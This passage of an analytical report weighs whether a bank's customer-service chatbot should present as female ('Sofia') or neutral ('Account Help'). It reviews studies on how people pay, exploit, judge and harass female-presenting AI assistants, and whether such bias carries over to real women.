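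Letting users choose the chatbot's gender removes the need to find one design that suits everyone. It also makes sense given Aumüller and colleagues' finding that men and women prefer different avatars. x.ai let customers choose, but only between Amy and Andrew. A bank could add a logo and a face of ambiguous gender to the options.

Few customers may use such a menu, however. In Enock and Margetts' survey, 75% of regular users said they did not change the tone settings of their chatbots. If customers treat an avatar menu the same way, most will see whatever the bank has set as the default. Starting everyone with Sofia and offering Account Help in the settings would then be much the same as offering only Sofia. The bank could instead ask each customer to choose before the first chat, but that would add a step for someone who only wants to check a balance.

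People also choose differently in practice than in principle. Most respondents at the Edinburgh workshop wanted a robotic or gender-neutral voice. But when Enock and Margetts asked which voice people used for spoken replies, 34% said female, 27% male, 28% both and only 7.5% gender-neutral. This gap doesn't prove that people dislike neutral voices, because the workshop's audience was unusual and the apps may offer few neutral voices or default to a gendered one.

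A bank could test whether offering a choice of avatar helps by giving a random half of its customers a menu and the other half a fixed avatar, and comparing how many in each group come back. It could also give some customers the avatar they had picked in a survey weeks earlier, without showing them a menu, to see whether they value the avatar or the act of choosing it.

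## Evidence of harm, and the objections to it

Even if Sofia and Account Help were equally good for business, the bank would still have to consider whether Sofia does harm. Critics of female-presenting chatbots worry mainly about harm to women in general, not to the company's customers. Their argument has three premises: these chatbots present women as servants, people treat them worse than other chatbots, and the bad treatment or the stereotype carries over to real women.

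UNESCO's report on voice assistants, *I'd blush if I could* (West, Kraut and Ei Chew, 2019), makes the best-known version of the argument. Its title was Siri's reply to a sexist insult from a user. According to EQUALS's *I'd Blush if I Could* (2019), a page by the coalition that helped to produce the report, Apple had changed the reply to "I don't know how to respond to that" by April 2019, but Siri remained just as submissive. MIT Technology Review's *Female voice assistants fuel damaging gender stereotypes, says UN study* summarises the report's main claim that an assistant with a young woman's voice that sets reminders on command signals that women are docile helpers who are always available. UNESCO asked companies to stop making assistants female by default and to explore genderless voices.

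The report raised five concerns, listed in Neowin's *UN body raises concerns over digital assistants defaulting to female voices*. None of them strictly depends on speech:

| UNESCO's concern about female assistants | When it would apply to a text chatbot |
|---|---|
| They reflect, reinforce and spread gender bias | The chatbot has a woman's name or face |
| They model acceptance of harassment and abuse | It answers insults with jokes, flirtation or apologies |
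| They send messages about how women should respond to requests | It is female-presenting and deferential |
| They make women the face of errors in software that mostly men designed | It is female-presenting and often misunderstands customers |
| They have female characters defer to higher, often male, authorities | It passes difficult questions to male advisers |

The scale of the problem transfers less well from voice assistants to text chatbots. In an announcement on GCED Clearinghouse, UNESCO describes the vast majority of voice assistants as female in name, voice and personality, and says that nearly half a billion people used Siri. By comparison, about half of the company chatbots in the chatbots.org directory were female-presenting, and most leading general assistants have no gender in their name or icon. Other people in a room, including children, can also hear someone give orders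 to a female voice, whereas usually only the customer sees a chat with a bot such as Sofia.

### Whether female chatbots cast women as servants

A single bank chatbot called Sofia implies little about women, since some bank staff are women and any character needs some identity. The premise concerns a pattern across many chatbots, and the directory counts showed one for customer service in 2019.

The male majority among Character.AI's characters is weak evidence against this premise. Many of those men are bosses, billionaires and soldiers, so a person who used both kinds of chatbot would still meet women as helpers and men in positions of command.

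Critics disagree about why the pattern is wrong. Zdenek objected that giving a tool a woman's face makes the woman on the screen something to use, which would be demeaning even if no customer changed their view of women. Experiments cannot refute that objection, because it concerns what the character means. A defender could answer that Sofia represents a competent adviser, not a servant, and that much depends on how she is written. People who read the German phone contract chat rated the female chatbot, Klara, no lower for competence than the male one.

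UNESCO's claim that female assistants reinforce bias implies that using them changes how people think or behave, so supporting it requires evidence about users.

### Johan and Johanna

In 2026, researchers from the University of Limerick, the University of Zurich and SKEMA Business School published an experiment in which people could pay their AI assistants. *Identical AI assistants, unequal pay* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) describes how 189 knowledge workers brainstormed workplace problems in virtual reality with several assistants, all running on the same OpenAI language model. *There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) lists the assistants as a traditional chatbot, a desktop robot with no face, and a human-like avatar that sat next to the participant.

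The avatar was either Johan, with a man's voice, jeans and a T-shirt, or Johanna, with a woman's voice and a skirt. After a task, participants divided up to four real Swiss francs between themselves and the assistant. Loupia (2026) gives the size of the two groups in *Une IA présentée comme une femme reçoit 10 % d'argent en moins*.

| | Johan | Johanna |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 93 | 96 |
| Average payment | 2.96 francs | 2.54 francs |
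| Share of the four francs | 74% | 63.5% |

Headlines reported that the female assistant would get 10% less, and *Female AI agents would get paid less than male ones, study finds* (Tilo, 2026) gives the figure as 10.25%. This matches the pay gap as a share of the four-franc pot. The gap was 0.42 francs and 10.25% of the pot is 0.41 francs, a difference that rounding in the two averages could explain. Johanna therefore received about ten percentage points less of the pot than Johan, which is about 14% less pay (0.42 of his 2.96 francs).

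Euronews' *Female AI agents would get paid 10% less than male ones* (2026) also reported that people tend to trust male agents more. But in the passage of the paper that Tilo quotes, the researchers reported no significant difference in trust or in how much credit people gave the assistant for the work. They did find differences in how much people paid the assistants and in how human the assistants seemed. Both men and women paid Johanna less.

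Participants rated Johanna as less human-like than Johan, although the two avatars had scored about the same in a pilot study. Borau and colleagues had found the opposite in 2021, with female bots seeming more human than male ones. The researchers therefore can't say whether Johanna earned less for being female or for seeming less human. With only one avatar of each gender, the cause could also be something particular to Johanna, such as her face, voice or skirt.

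The researchers interviewed 34 of the participants, and 30 said they would trust and pay a male and a female assistant equally. The researchers call this a "metacognitive blind spot". But if each person worked with only Johan or only Johanna, as the group sizes suggest, nobody could have noticed paying one less than the other. The gap is between the groups, and an interviewee who paid Johanna two francs might have paid Johan the same. The interviews show that people believe in equal treatment, but they don't show that any particular person acted against that belief.

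The session lasted 30 minutes and took place in one country, and the researchers described the money as funding for the AI's development, not as a wage. For the bank, the main limit is that the experiment signalled gender through a body and a voice. The experiment also included a text chatbot, but the reports mention no male and female versions of it. It is still unknown whether people would pay a text chatbot called Johanna less than one called Johan.

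### Exploiting a partner with a female label

Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, used much simpler cues, closer to those of a text chatbot. They had 402 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma online, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The pair does best if both cooperate, but each player can earn more by defecting while the other cooperates. Participants learned from an icon and a line of text whether their partner was a human or an AI bot, and whether it was male, female, non-binary or without a gender.

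Participants also predicted what their partner would do, which allowed the researchers to separate two reasons for defecting. Participants who defected when they expected cooperation were exploiting their partner, while those who expected their partner to defect may have acted out of distrust. The table shows how often each happened, calculated from the published percentages, with human and AI partners combined.

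| What participants did | Partner labelled female | Partner labelled male |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 59% | 40% |
| Defected, expecting the partner to cooperate | 20% | 11% |
| Defected, expecting the partner to defect | 21% | 49% |

Participants exploited female-labelled partners almost twice as often as male-labelled ones, but they also cooperated with the female-labelled partners far more often. A player earns more when the other side cooperates, so a female-labelled partner would have finished with more points than a male-labelled one that made the same choices. Whether the female label led to worse treatment depends on whether one measures exploitation or total points.

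The study's summary reports that people exploited female-labelled AI more than female-labelled humans. They were more willing to exploit AI than humans across gender labels, and exploitation was the motive for 41% of defections against AI partners and 30% of those against humans. People also exploited partners labelled female more than those labelled male, so this motive was most common against female-labelled AI.

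There is less evidence of an extra penalty for being both female and AI. In the 2024 preprint of *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, participants cooperated with 62.2% of female-labelled humans and 55.0% of female-labelled AI agents. This was the only statistically significant difference among four such comparisons (p = 0.038). A single test of all the labels together found no reliable difference between the patterns for humans and AI (p = 0.49).

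Women cooperated about equally often with AI partners (51.9%) and human partners (52.9%). Men cooperated less often with AI (42.7%) than with humans (47.9%), which Bazazi and colleagues attribute to men's greater tendency to exploit AI partners.

Few bank customers can gain at a chatbot's expense. The nearest equivalent might be a customer who invents a story to get a fee refunded, and does so more readily with a chatbot named Sofia than with one named David. The bank could check its records for this, but it would have to find out which stories were false.

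### Female AI with authority

People may also judge female AI more harshly in roles other than servant. In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (Cui and Yasseri, 2025), participants worked in teams of three under a human or AI manager, presented as male, female or of unspecified gender. One task was to identify a robber from a written description. The manager then chose the team's best performer for an extra award.

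People who won the award liked their manager better than people who did not, whatever the manager's gender. Those who did not win judged female managers more harshly, especially female AI managers. If that holds for banks, having Sofia turn down loans instead of answering questions would remove the servant stereotype but expose the chatbot to a different one.

Brünker and colleagues found no difference in the ratings of their office assistants. But ratings and payments can diverge, as they did with Johanna.

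### Insults and sexual remarks

Writers on the abuse of assistants most often cite a figure of 5%. Dezeen's *United Nations criticises voice assistants for promoting gender biases* gives it as a conservative estimate of the share of all voice assistant interactions that are sexually explicit. The number very probably comes from Robin Labs, the maker of an assistant for commercial drivers. If so, it is one company's count for one product, whose users were mostly alone in a vehicle, and not an estimate for assistants in general.

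Even an accurate 5% figure would not show that a woman's name attracts abuse, since people might say the same things to a male assistant. Showing that requires a comparison between female and male versions. Brahnam and De Angeli's *Gender Affordances of Conversational Agents* (2012) compared text chatbots in this way and found that female-presenting ones received more sexual attention and more swear words than male-presenting ones. This is the most direct support for the claim that people treat female text chatbots worse. However, the study is old, and people talked to its chatbots for the sake of conversation, whereas a bank's customer usually just wants to check a balance.

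The abuse seems to be rarer when people have a task to complete. People rarely asked x.ai's Amy out, and the African travel agency's customers did not harass agents with female names more than agents with male names.

UNESCO also objected to how the assistant replies, which a developer can change without changing the chatbot's gender. Poncho, the male cartoon cat, stopped answering users who would not apologise. Sofia could do the same, or hand the chat over to a person. Deciding what counts as submissive is hard, though. Apple's revised reply, "I don't know how to respond to that", neither thanks the user nor objects, and EQUALS still considers it too meek.

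### Whether the treatment carries over to women

The experiments above mostly show people applying their existing expectations about women and men to machines, whether to Johanna or to a label on a screen. For female-presenting chatbots to do the harm that critics fear, using them must also change how people think about or treat women.

Bazazi and colleagues mention carry-over as a possible side effect but did not test it. LMU's press release on their study, *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI*, warns that human-like AI risks reinforcing existing biases. The researchers who created Johanna did not test carry-over either, and one short session would have been a poor way to do so. Most of the predicted harm depends on carry-over, yet it is the premise with the least evidence.

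One possible harm is that a customer who gets used to swearing at a chatbot called Sofia might become ruder to the women in the call centre. This assumes that people carry habits from machines to humans, which they often don't. Someone who kicks a vending machine does not usually kick a shop assistant. Such a carry-over is harder to rule out with a chatbot that writes like a person, because the customer types to Sofia and to a human adviser in the same window, sometimes within the same conversation.

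The other possibility is that seeing women in service roles strengthens the belief that such work is for women, even among customers who are always polite. There is some indirect evidence for this. In *Online Images Amplify Gender Bias* (2024), Guilbeault and colleagues had people search Google for either pictures or written descriptions of occupations. Those who searched for pictures came away with more gender-biased beliefs about them. So pictures that link a job with a gender can affect what people believe, at least when they are looking for pictures of that job. A small portrait in the corner of a chat window gets much less attention, though customers may see it every week for years.

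A bank could test this directly by giving new customers a chatbot called Sofia, David or Account Help at random, keeping them on the same version for a year, and then comparing how they write to human advisers who have women's names. If 10% of customers who had used Account Help were rude to these advisers, and 11% of those who had used Sofia were, the bank would need about 15,000 customers in each group who later contacted an adviser to have a good chance of detecting the difference. To test beliefs too, it could ask customers at the end of the year to picture a bank clerk and a bank manager, and record the gender they imagined for each.

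Such a study would have to be long as well as large. The argument is about repeated exposure, so a null result after one conversation would be only weak evidence against it.

### Neutral designs that people see as male

One objection to removing Sofia is that customers will give Account Help a gender anyway. Enock and Margetts surveyed regular chatbot users in Britain, and many saw a gender in the chatbots they used. In the same survey, 45% found talking to a chatbot slightly human-like, 36% moderately so and only 12% not at all, which may explain why a logo does not prevent this.

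The objection shows that neutral design is imperfect. Still, nearly half of those users saw no gender, whereas almost everyone would see one in a chatbot with a woman's name and photograph.

Another issue is who is responsible for the bias. Fossa and Sucameli, in their ethical analysis of conversational agents, ask whether developers may deliberately trigger gender biases to make conversations go better. A bank that chooses a woman because customers expect women to be kind is doing this, whereas a bank whose customers imagine a man behind Account Help is not using the stereotype for its own ends.

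However, Fossa and Sucameli's own analysis weakens this defence. They treat the chatbot's role and tasks as gender cues, so a developer who calls a genderless chatbot a "personal assistant" can foresee that many people will picture a woman. That makes lack of intent a weaker excuse. The bank would have to look at the chatbot's job title and the wording of its replies as well as its name, and ask some customers what gender, if any, they picture.

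A related objection is that taking women's names off chatbots would leave male as the default. If people who have to give ChatGPT a gender choose male because it seems competent, they might still see clever machines as male when chatbots are neutral, and the old link between men and expertise would stay.

This is a good reason not to replace every Sofia with a David, but it doesn't justify the present pattern of female chatbots in support and male ones in law and coding. The effect of a name depends on the job. A chatbot named David that answers questions about lost cards goes against the stereotype, but one that gives investment advice while Sofia books the appointments fits it. A company with a dozen chatbots could draw their names at random, so that neither gender ends up with the service jobs. This might have a drawback, since Bazazi and colleagues' participants cooperated with only about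 40% of male-labelled AI partners, mostly because they expected them to defect.

### Users who want a woman

Some users have better reasons than habit for wanting a female chatbot. In the menstrual health study by Shahnawaz and colleagues, one woman felt able to ask personal questions once the chatbot's grammar suggested it was a woman. A rule against all gender cues would have taken that comfort away from her. She was only one of 13 users, but a health service for a stigmatised subject may care a great deal about people who would otherwise not ask.

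Her preference came from wanting to avoid discussing menstruation with a man and had little to do with wanting a servant. By contrast, Cui and Yasseri cite a finding that male users preferred feminine, apologetic voice assistants. A company that satisfies that preference is selling the stereotype of women as servile.

Fossa and Sucameli's question is useful here because it concerns why a developer triggers a bias as well as whether a cue is present. The same feminine verb could be defensible in a clinic's chatbot but hard to defend in a bank's, especially if the bank could get the same benefit another way. For likeability, it probably could, since rewriting the exam chatbot's replies to be more empathetic made it considerably more likeable without any name or face.

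The menstrual health service might have an alternative too. Its user hesitated because she didn't know whether a man was on the other end. An opening message would address that worry by explaining that the chatbot is a program and stating truthfully who can read the conversation. The developers could test whether this worked as well as "karungi".
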